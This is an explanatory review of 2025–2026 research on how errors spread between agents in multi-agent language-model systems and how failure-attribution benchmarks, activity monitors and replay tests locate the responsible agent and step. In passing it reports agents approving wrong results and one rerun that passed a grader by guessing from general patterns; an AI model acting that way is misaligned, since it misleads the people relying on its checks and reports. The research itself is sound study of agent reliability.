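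When agents communicate in prose, one mistake can also come back in several forms. Suppose a research agent wrongly reports that a supplier has lost its license. A second agent writes that the supplier "faces regulatory problems", a third summarizes both messages, and the first agent reads the summary as confirmation. All three messages come from the same mistake, much as the high risk scores and the falling sales did in the seller example.

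In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chain-shaped systems, the error advanced one agent at a time. The researchers' model gives an agent a new chance to adopt the error each time it receives a message containing it. If that chance is 20% per message, an agent that receives three such messages has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of adopting the error, even if all three trace back to the same source.

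### Whether more stages mean more checking

Developers often add agents in the hope that later ones will catch earlier mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, October 2025) tested whether they do, using chains of three agents that answer multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after reading the proposal, and a critic reviews the work and gives the final answer. Barrak built eight chains from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran them on 673 programming, logic and school-exam questions.

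Because each question had a known answer, simple rules could mark every stage:

- A stage *repairs* an answer if the previous stage was wrong and it is right.
- A stage *harms* an answer if the previous stage was right and it is wrong.
- If the final answer is wrong, the critic gets the blame if the executor had been right. If the executor was wrong too, it gets the blame if the planner had been right. If all three were wrong, the planner gets the blame.

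| Model | Role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Claude | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| Gemini | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The paper doesn't give the denominator of these percentages, but they match counts of exam questions exactly. For example, 10.01% is 79 of the 789 exam questions that Claude handled as executor. The rates therefore seem to count all questions, including those that needed no repair, so a model looks like a better checker if it follows a weak model. Claude followed GPT-4o in one of its three chains as executor, while Gemini never did.

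Readers can use the paper's other figures to calculate how many exam answers were wrong before and after the checking. Each question counts once for every chain that answered it.

| Planner | Answers | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |
| Claude | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| Gemini | 789 | 58 | 57 |

The later stages removed most of the errors when the planner was weak, but when Gemini was the planner, two more stages raised the total by only one correct answer out of 789. On the programming questions, the chains that began with Gemini finished with four wrong answers, one more than Gemini had given as planner. Some of the later agents were weaker models, but even a chain of three Geminis did little better than one, scoring 93.5% on the exam questions, compared with 92.4% for a single Gemini, and 85.2% on logic, compared with 84.5%.

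Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence on whether the chain fails. This conclusion is partly a result of the blame rule, which assigns the failure to the planner whenever all three agents get a question wrong, even though the executor and the critic were given the same question.

The study also attributes large gains over plain chains to its structured handoffs. The largest gain was with three Claudes on the programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude got about 96% of these questions right as planner, before it had read another model's answer, and only 54% when it answered alone outside the chain. Almost all the improvement must have come before the first handoff, perhaps from different instructions.

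### Copying a colleague's wrong answer

An agent sometimes copies an earlier agent's mistake even when it has everything it needs to correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' answers with and without a message from an upstream agent, across five sets of questions and five models. In both cases, the agent had the documents or database description it needed to answer the question.

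The agents could correctly answer 2,667 of the questions without the colleague's message. After reading it, they answered 297 of these (11.1%) incorrectly. In the worst combination of model and questions, the rate was 32%. The researchers checked 82 of these errors in detail and found that in 77 the agent had given the same wrong answer as the message. The agents often cited the right evidence and then gave the colleague's answer.

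Letting the agent answer before it read the message didn't protect its answer, and neither did telling it to give priority to the evidence. On the database questions, one model lost 17 right answers when it tried again after reading the message, but only 2 when it tried again without one, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain most of the losses. When the researchers kept the evidence the same and reversed the message's conclusion, accuracy rose or fell depending on whether the conclusion was right.

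Messages also rescued many answers. For agents that had their own evidence, the help and the harm nearly canceled out, with an average effect of −0.6 percentage points. A filter that removes unreliable messages could do better, but only if it is accurate enough. On the database questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a right one lowered it by 20.7. If a share *p* of the removed messages are wrong, the filter helps when

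10.9*p* > 20.7(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to exceed about 66%. On another set of questions, where agents rarely gained from losing a wrong message, the filter would have to be right about 94% of the time.

A message with a wrong conclusion can still improve the next agent's answer, so an investigator who finds one can't assume that it did harm. When Kimi K2.6 was the upstream model on one set of questions, its wrong messages lowered the next agent's score by 23 points on the 18 questions that agent could answer alone, but raised it by 19 points on the 69 it couldn't. Kimi's reasoning often mentioned the right answer before reaching a wrong one, and the next agent picked it out.

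Similar failures occur when agents discuss a question over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (October 2026) classified 3,211 failed discussions about medicine, coding, finance and other subjects in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Most failures involved poor recovery from mistakes or poor group decisions, and a wrong first answer alone explained fewer. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers.

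*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from a forecasting experiment. In the first, a minority of the agents had the right view but dropped it after the others criticized it. In the second, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance. The chain still produced a confident probability, so anyone who read only the last agent's forecast would have thought it was well supported.

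### The same claim, labeled as someone else's

Whether a model points out a mistake can depend on where the mistake appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other runs, they presented the same claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, usually with 30 problems each, and kept only problems where the model had let the claim stand when nobody asked it to check.

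In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label made the model significantly more likely to name and reject the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17% of the false claims in its own reasoning and 70% of those presented as a stored memory. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 7 points, so the second mention alone doesn't explain the difference. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help much either.

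The relabeling had no significant effect on how often the final answers were right, because the models often recalculated the right value without commenting on the wrong one. This makes a log harder for an investigator to interpret, since an agent that says nothing about a mistake may have accepted it or worked around it.

In a separate test, Qwen adopted planted claims from its own reasoning 83% of the time, while models adopted claims from outside at most 3.3% of the time. One sentence telling Qwen to treat the stored memory as true without checking it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. Developers who write such a sentence to help agents cooperate could remove most of the agents' resistance to each other's errors.

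Gong and colleagues found that it made no difference whether a claim was attributed to a "teammate", to an unverified tool or to no source. None of these conditions told the agent that the claim was its own, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Gong and colleagues' result does suggest that calling a source unverified offers little protection. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), however, when models changed their answers, they tended to side with whichever source the researchers had presented as more trustworthy, even against the user.

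The gap between how readily models correct their own claims and those of others may also be closing. In November, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reported that the tested models corrected every wrong answer, whether the label attributed it to them or to another source. The questions may have been too easy to reveal an effect of the labels, and the difference might return with harder ones.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

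Errors also depend on how agents are connected. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks and giving every arrangement about the same total budget for reasoning. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a last step joins their results without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also communicate directly.

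| Structure | Tasks completed | Estimated error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column shows how much extra work errors cause, which the researchers estimated from the text in the agents' logs. It doesn't compare failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so independent teams can't have failed 17.2 times as often. They failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often, and centralized teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent.

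Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other features of each team. They think coordination overhead explains the differences better. The agents in the independent teams never communicate, so those teams show what happens when nobody compares the agents' results, not how errors pass from one agent to another.

Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a centralized team completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On Minecraft planning tasks, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the team 28.2%. To build a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory,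 although a third agent could have done the whole job.

A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. In independent teams, agents failed to use previously established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. But more connections between agents also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

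### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A coordinator or a critic may accept an answer because several agents agree on it. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 81/82, or about 99%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 90% of the time, the same as for one agent alone.

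Agents built on the same model have the same training, so they may well make the same mistakes. Barrak's results give a rough measure of this. Gemini alone got 20 of the 263 exam questions wrong. If three Geminis had failed independently, a majority of them would have been wrong on only about 4 questions, but the chain of three got 17 wrong. On the logic questions, one Gemini got 44 wrong and the chain got 42 wrong, compared with about 18 expected from a majority of three if failures were independent. The comparison isn't exact, because the later agents read the earlier answers instead of voting separately. Copying may therefore explain part of the overlap, but agreement that comes from copying is no better evidence that an answer is right.

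*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that stronger models can make this worse. It reports that large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small ones remained more independent. One suggested reason is that capable models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents defer to them more readily.

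There is little evidence that mixing different models in a team remedies the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than comparable teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. When Gong and colleagues removed a wrong message and gave the question to a different model, accuracy recovered substantially, but a replacement from the same family helped about as much as one from another. The replacement's own accuracy explained most of the variation in how much it helped. A different model can add an independent opinion, but it does the team more harm than good if that opinion is usually worse.

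### Inheriting another agent's code

An agent's mistake can outlast the conversation in which it happened. When a coding agent changes files, the next agent starts from the changed files, often without any record of why they were changed. Earlier tests of coding agents reset the software after every bug, so they couldn't measure how mistakes carry over.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 sequences, in which later bugs involved some of the same code as earlier ones. The study tested seven models with three ways of managing the agent's record of its work. Average success per bug was 58.9% when each bug began with the project's own correct fixes for all the earlier bugs, but 36.5% when the agent inherited whatever its predecessors had left behind.

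The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show where the loss occurred:

| Position of the bug | Solved after correct earlier fixes | Solved after the agent's own earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The first bug is the same in both conditions, and results on it are nearly the same. When the earlier fixes were correct, the later bugs were easier than the first, so their difficulty can't explain the decline.

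For the simplest of the three setups, Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had solved the bug when it started from correct code, so they attribute those failures to the inherited state. This comparison simulates fixing everything upstream at once, so it can distinguish inherited errors from a hard bug but can't identify which earlier change was responsible. Agents also vary from run to run, so luck probably explains some of the 318 failures, though the steady results on first bugs suggest that it can't explain most of the overall decline.

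Some agents had changed too much. In a project called amaranth, the correct fix for one bug altered four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. More often, agents had changed too little. Among failures that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, this was about nine times as common a cause as changing too much. In MONAI, for example, a correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later agent made the right change to its own file but still failed a test because the first agent had not made the other necessary edits.

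It seems harsh to blame the first MONAI agent, since it did what was requested in the report. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports. As with the caption system, there was no specification to judge the agent by. A human programmer might have read more of the surrounding code or might have stopped at two files.

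Letting agents keep the conversation from earlier bugs barely helped, with average success at 36.9%. GPT-5.5 improved by almost five points, while the other models gained little or nothing. Relative to the correct-code condition, success fell by 33% when agents kept the full record of their current work, by 40% when a summary replaced the old conversation, and by 41% when a separate agent did the editing. A bad change stays in the code even if the agent has a note about it, and a summary may leave out details needed for the next fix.

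### Fourteen types of failure

To compare failures across systems, engineers need common names for them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of 14 types from a close analysis of 150 logs. Their full collection has more than 1,600 labeled logs from seven agent systems. The types fall into three groups:

- Faults in the system's design, such as agents that ignore the task's instructions, repeat steps or lose the conversation history.
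- Faults between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information or ignoring what another agent said.
- Faults in checking, such as stopping too early, skipping a check or approving a wrong result.

Annotators could apply the list consistently, with agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the list reflects the systems it came from, in which agents share a workspace and a process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private records and finds that three of the listed failure types don't arise among them, including the loss of a shared history. Other failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

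A label also describes what happened in a run without showing that it affected the outcome. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 types to logs from another agent system and compared failed runs with successful ones. The largest difference was in incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
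|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

An incorrect verification is clearly a warning sign, but many runs that contain one still succeed. If half of GPT-OSS-120B's runs failed, then 50/(94 + 50), or 35%, of the runs with an incorrect verification would still have succeeded. An investigator who finds an incorrect verification in a failed run has a plausible cause, but still has to show that a correct one would have prevented the failure.

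## Naming the responsible agent from the log, 2025–2026

An engineer who suspects a bad verification still has to find the one that caused the failure, and logs can be long. *Fine-MFA* (2026) collects 107 failed runs of screen-operating agents, with a median log length of 167 steps. So since 2025, researchers have tried using language models to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution. Scores have risen a great deal, but two audits from October 2026 found that on some test sets, a rule that ignores the log's meaning scores just as well.

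### The earliest fatal mistake

Who&When (2025) was the first widely used benchmark for identifying the responsible agent from a log. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Experts noted which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step, and why. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a hand-designed system.

The creators of Who&When also wrote the definition of the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, as a formula. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τᵢₜ be the run that would have followed if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The candidates are

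*C*(τ) = {(*i*, *t*) : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τᵢₜ) = 0},

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest *t*.

Suppose a research agent copies a wrong price at step 4, a second agent uses it in a calculation at step 7, and a checker approves the total at step 9. If a correct action at any of these steps would have made the run succeed, all three are candidates, and the definition selects step 4 because it is the earliest. That choice is a convention. It suits an engineer who wants to stop errors at their source, but one who wants to improve the checker would care more about step 9.

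The definition can also select nothing. If the research agent gets the price wrong at step 4 and the quantity wrong at step 5, correcting either one alone still leaves a wrong total, so *C*(τ) is empty even though the agent made two mistakes.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of asking a model for the answer:

- The model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- The model reads the log one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error.
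- The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A log of 32 steps takes five such decisions.

Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for naming the responsible agent, averaging 53.5%. Going step by step was the most accurate for naming the responsible step, but averaged only 14.2%. These averages cover both kinds of system, and include tests where the model was given the task's correct answer and tests where it was not. The best individual results for naming the step were 25.5% on the algorithm-assembled teams and 8.8% on the hand-designed system, whose logs are about three times as long.

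### Experts who disagree

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the Who&When labels, or roughly 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their cases and disagreed on some. They had to imagine what would have happened after a correction because they didn't rerun the systems.

Some of the uncertainty came from the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read. If an agent doesn't use a figure, for example, an investigator needs to know whether it had received that figure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log.

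Better records wouldn't remove all the disagreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts received the complete logs of 289 runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure, with a reason and a better action. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects agents to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Both read the log correctly, but without a specification they have different ideas of what a good run would have looked like.

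In and colleagues therefore keep all the experts' answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. An engineer can start with a step that all three marked and postpone one that only a single expert marked. In and colleagues also found that a model asked several times gives varied answers that match different experts' views. They argue that the low scores on Who&When reflect the single-answer labels, not the models' ability. This is probably partly true, but asking several times also gives a model more chances to name a marked step, and an engineer with time for one repair still has to choose a single step.

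Annotators agree much more when the categories are broader. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of software-engineering tasks, uses broad categories that separate an agent's own failures from defects in the task. Its annotators reached an agreement of 0.929, where 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to name a component and a step. Those annotators reached 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on a similar scale before they discussed the hard cases.

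Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different rule from Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they blame the later agent, because the run could still have succeeded until then. In the wrong-price example, they would name the checker at step 9 instead of the research agent at step 4. A model trained on one rule would therefore lose points under the other, even if it identified every error in the run.

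### What full records add

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. It records each agent's instructions, everything the agent read, and what it wrote. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this record to test how much a model depended on them to name the responsible agent. They gave the model the correct answer to each task and let it search the record freely.

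| Record available | Agent named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without system descriptions | 57% | 23% |
| Without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports relative gains from full records of 22% for agents and 76% for steps. In percentage points the gains are nearly equal, at 12 and 13, but the relative gain for steps is much larger because it starts from a lower base. Still, 30% accuracy for steps is far better than guessing. Runs from two of the systems that *ReCast* (2026) uses average 25 steps, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

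A complete text log may not be enough to explain a failure when agents work from images, because an agent that clicks the wrong button may still describe its action sensibly in words. In *Fine-MFA*, 145 of 270 failures by robots in simulated environments and agents using computer screens could not be explained without visual evidence.

### Planting one error in a successful run

Researchers can avoid arguments about where an error began by planting the error themselves. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built 12,326 failed runs this way for *Who&When Pro*, including some that involve images and video. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, make the agent commit an error there, and let it continue. If the run then fails, they label that step as the source of the failure. The *whowhen pro* dataset page lists 17 kinds of error, such as inventing a fact, drifting from the goal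 or relying too much on another agent.

Labels from planted errors have a much better basis than an expert's guess. The steps before the error come from a run that succeeded, so none of them prevented success, and the original action at the planted step worked at least once. But planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own, which often grow out of a small misunderstanding that looks reasonable at the time.

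Models do much better on planted errors. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", with little room left to improve.

### The best scores so far

Researchers have also made progress on the original Who&When. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures with known causes, and the model beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. In October, *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the best results yet with a method that needs no special training. The method first works out which earlier results each step used. It then lists suspicious steps, follows each one's effects through the run, and asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure.

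In one example, an agent had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12, another agent retrieved a table with the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, the agent comparing the lists left that film out and used the next one down, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The table at step 12 was right, so the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

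The table compares this method with simply giving the same model, GLM-5.2, the whole log.

| Who&When result | Whole log | Deng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Within one step | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% |

The method identifies the exact step almost three times as often, but most of this advantage disappears when near misses count as correct. Much of the improvement therefore comes from choosing correctly between neighboring steps. This matters for an automatic repair tool, which needs the exact step, but much less for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

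On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, the same method identified the exact step 80.3% of the time. It identified the responsible agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs where that question applied. But the plain whole-log approach found 69.7% of the steps on Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. The planted errors in Who&When Pro seem much easier to find, so 80.3% is a poor predictor of the method's accuracy on ordinary failures.

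### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well a rule could locate a failure without reading the run. They used simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, where a run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

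The rule does well because of how the researchers had to label these failures. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the right result. If an agent cancels a ticket it can't restore, that step is decisive. But most agents failed by giving up, often by handing the customer to a human. The right result was still reachable when they stopped, so no single step had ruined the run. In those cases, the researchers by convention labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

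In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the accuracy of rules based on position fell to near chance. The other 89% of runs contain no decisive step to identify.

Their remedy is to subtract what position alone can achieve:

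lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule.

Each position rule always names the same step, either the first, middle or last. To avoid favoring a rule that happens to fit the data, the researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, then repeat this many times. A method gets credit only if it beats the rule by more than chance would explain.

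| Test set | Best position rule | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, Llama 8B agent | Last step, 96% | 12% |
| Airline, Llama 8B agent | Last step, 88% | 53% |
| Airline, Llama 70B agent | Last step, 67% | 31% |
| Who&When, hand-designed system | Last step, 12% | 28% |
| Who&When, algorithm-assembled teams | First step, 16% | 52% |

For Who&When, the last column gives the best published results that Naagarajan and Streif found, which are well above those of the position rules. In the original Who&When paper, the best result on the hand-designed system was 8.8%, below the 12% from always naming the last step.

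The negative results on the customer-service runs don't show that models read logs badly. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, while the labels marked the moment the agent gave up. Mistral-Small-24B also did badly, with 41% right on the 8B agent's airline runs. When the researchers explained the labeling convention to it, its accuracy rose to 85%, still slightly below the rule's. The early causes that GPT-4o named may have been more useful to an engineer than the labels, since something earlier in the run usually leads an agent to give up.

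### Recognizing a planted error by its wording

Planted errors have a different weakness. If a planted error falsely claims that a book is ready to put away, a reader should have to compare that claim with other steps to notice that the agent never found the book. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether this comparison is necessary. They trained a simple word-weighting program to pick the most suspicious step, evaluating each one without access to the task or any other step.

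On 311 Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays a text game, the program found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time. On 3,276 runs of another system, the program was right 95.2% of the time. The words it relied on most in the game included "already", "so" and "now". The program may do well because the benchmark's creators plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, which could affect how the agent writes at that step, or because the step states the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. Xu and Gao couldn't separate these explanations.

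The game runs contained an even simpler clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error because the resumed run didn't record any, so anyone could find the answer without reading the text.

Xu and Gao tested whether models were finding the error by looking for where the reasoning stopped. They left the error in place, filled the empty steps after it with plausible reasoning, and asked the models again. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9, so neither had relied much on where the reasoning stopped. But two small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels fell from nearly 100% by between 31 and 99 points. These models had learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, so they would have been of little use on a real failure.

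This makes high scores from specially trained models suspect when the same process planted the errors in both the training and test runs. It is less of a worry for Deng and colleagues' method, which uses general models without training them on the labels. It also doesn't easily explain *AgenTracer*'s gains, because that model was trained partly on planted errors but did well on the natural failures in Who&When.

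Xu and Gao also recommend reporting how a model does on the cases that the simple program gets wrong, and checking whether a ranking depends on the mix of cases. These checks matter because two methods can get the same score by succeeding on different cases. On the 163 test failures in the AFTraj benchmark, the word program and GPT-4.1 were each right 82 times, but mostly on different runs.

| AFTraj failures | Word program | GPT-4.1 |
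|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The program leads by 17.6 points on planted errors and trails by 34.5 on natural ones. If a share *p* of the failures are planted, the two tie when

17.6*p* = 34.5(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 66%, almost exactly the share in the test set. With more natural failures, GPT-4.1 would win clearly. The planted and natural failures also come from different kinds of task, which may account for part of the gap.

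The scoring formula can matter just as much. Blaming every agent would be useless to an engineer and harmful in a dispute between firms. Yet in Aegis, a benchmark where several agents may be at fault, a rule that does this scored 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

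### What a model's internal activity reveals

A model may also have more information about a failure than its answer contains. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave small open models the Who&When logs and recorded their internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They trained a linear classifier on the numbers from the end of each step to tell failing steps from the rest, then predicted that the step with the highest score was the failing one.

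On logs from the algorithm-assembled teams, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model directly. The classifier also beat direct questions for the six other models Zheng and colleagues tried, on both kinds of log. They conclude that the models contain the information but don't express it.

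Some of a model's attention heads, which determine what earlier text it draws on, tend to focus on the failing step. Other heads have the most influence on the answer. The researchers chose a step by a vote across the first group, then adjusted the second group's activity to favor that step in the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 30.2%, about twice what questions alone achieved, without giving it the right answers during the test.

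Zheng and colleagues compare their classifier only with prompting, which is somewhat unfair because the classifier learned from labeled Who&When logs and the prompted model did not. Xu and Gao showed that a classifier trained on labels can learn clues that have little to do with understanding a failure. Comparing this classifier with one trained on the same labels but using only the words in the logs would better test whether the model's internal activity adds anything. Position alone can't explain the result, since the best rule based only on position gets about 16% on these logs.

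The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 63 logs, which would mean the classifier was right on 30 and the questioned model on 9. Larger models have closed much of the gap without any access to their internals. When Zheng and colleagues asked the newer GPT-5.6 Terra directly, it named the right step 52.4% of the time on the same kind of log. On the longer logs from the hand-designed system, the best such result was 39.3%, from Claude Opus 4.8.

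Internal activity seems more immediately useful for finding failed runs than for finding the step at fault. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far each step's activity was from the activity they had seen in successful runs, using no failure labels. Given one failed and one successful customer-service run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% when runs were ranked by log length. But the step with the most unusual activity was usually not the one labeled as at fault, and in the shop runs it matched the label only 12% of the time.

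Even when used only as an alarm, the monitor needs engineers to read the logs it flags. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of good runs, the monitor flags about 95 good runs and 32 bad ones, so about three quarters of the flagged logs contain no failure to explain.

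## Re-running failed agents to test a cause, 2025–2026

Anyone who names a decisive step from a log is predicting that the run would have succeeded with a different action at that step. Since 2025, several groups have tested such predictions by replay, restoring a run to an earlier state and letting the agent continue. Nushi and colleagues used the same simulated fix on captions, but it is harder with agents, which may act differently on each run and can change things outside the log.

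### From guesses to tests

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and found 14 of the experts' labels doubtful. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes, so no single step stood out. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Reading the logs more carefully can't settle such cases if even the experts can't say what would have happened had a step gone differently.

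The training labels for *AgenTracer* came partly from an early form of replay. A model given the right answer proposed a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the system reran everything after it. If the run still failed, the model moved to the next step. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. Ma and colleagues had a model guess the faulty step in each of the agents' attempts at a task, then edited the coordinator's plan or message at that point and resumed the run three times. The resumed runs succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on research tasks and 49% of the time on math problems.

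A resumed run that fails can also be informative. In one case, the model attributed a web agent's failure to not finding a file, so the edit was an instruction to open it. The run still failed after the agent opened the file, because the agent had already opened it the first time. Ma and colleagues count a proposed cause as refuted when the agent follows the edited instruction and makes little or no further progress. But on the two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't follow the edited instruction. One agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

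Some methods that look like replay still rely on predicted outcomes. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced single steps in failed runs and report that this repaired 555 of 1,299 runs (42.7%). They executed the repaired code for the programming tasks. For the other three sets of tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the new step would have led to success.

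### When a rerun succeeds by luck

Even a real rerun can mislead, because the agent might have succeeded without the correction. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues used three agent systems and 200 web tasks to measure how unstable agent runs are. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. When they reran 536 failed runs from the start, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. An engineer who made a harmless change to one of these systems and reran a successful task would therefore see it fail about half the time.

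Luan and colleagues also found a rerun that got the right answer without fixing anything. The task was to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agents had read did not contain the data. One rerun answered 30%, which the grader accepted, although the agent stated that it was relying on general historical patterns.

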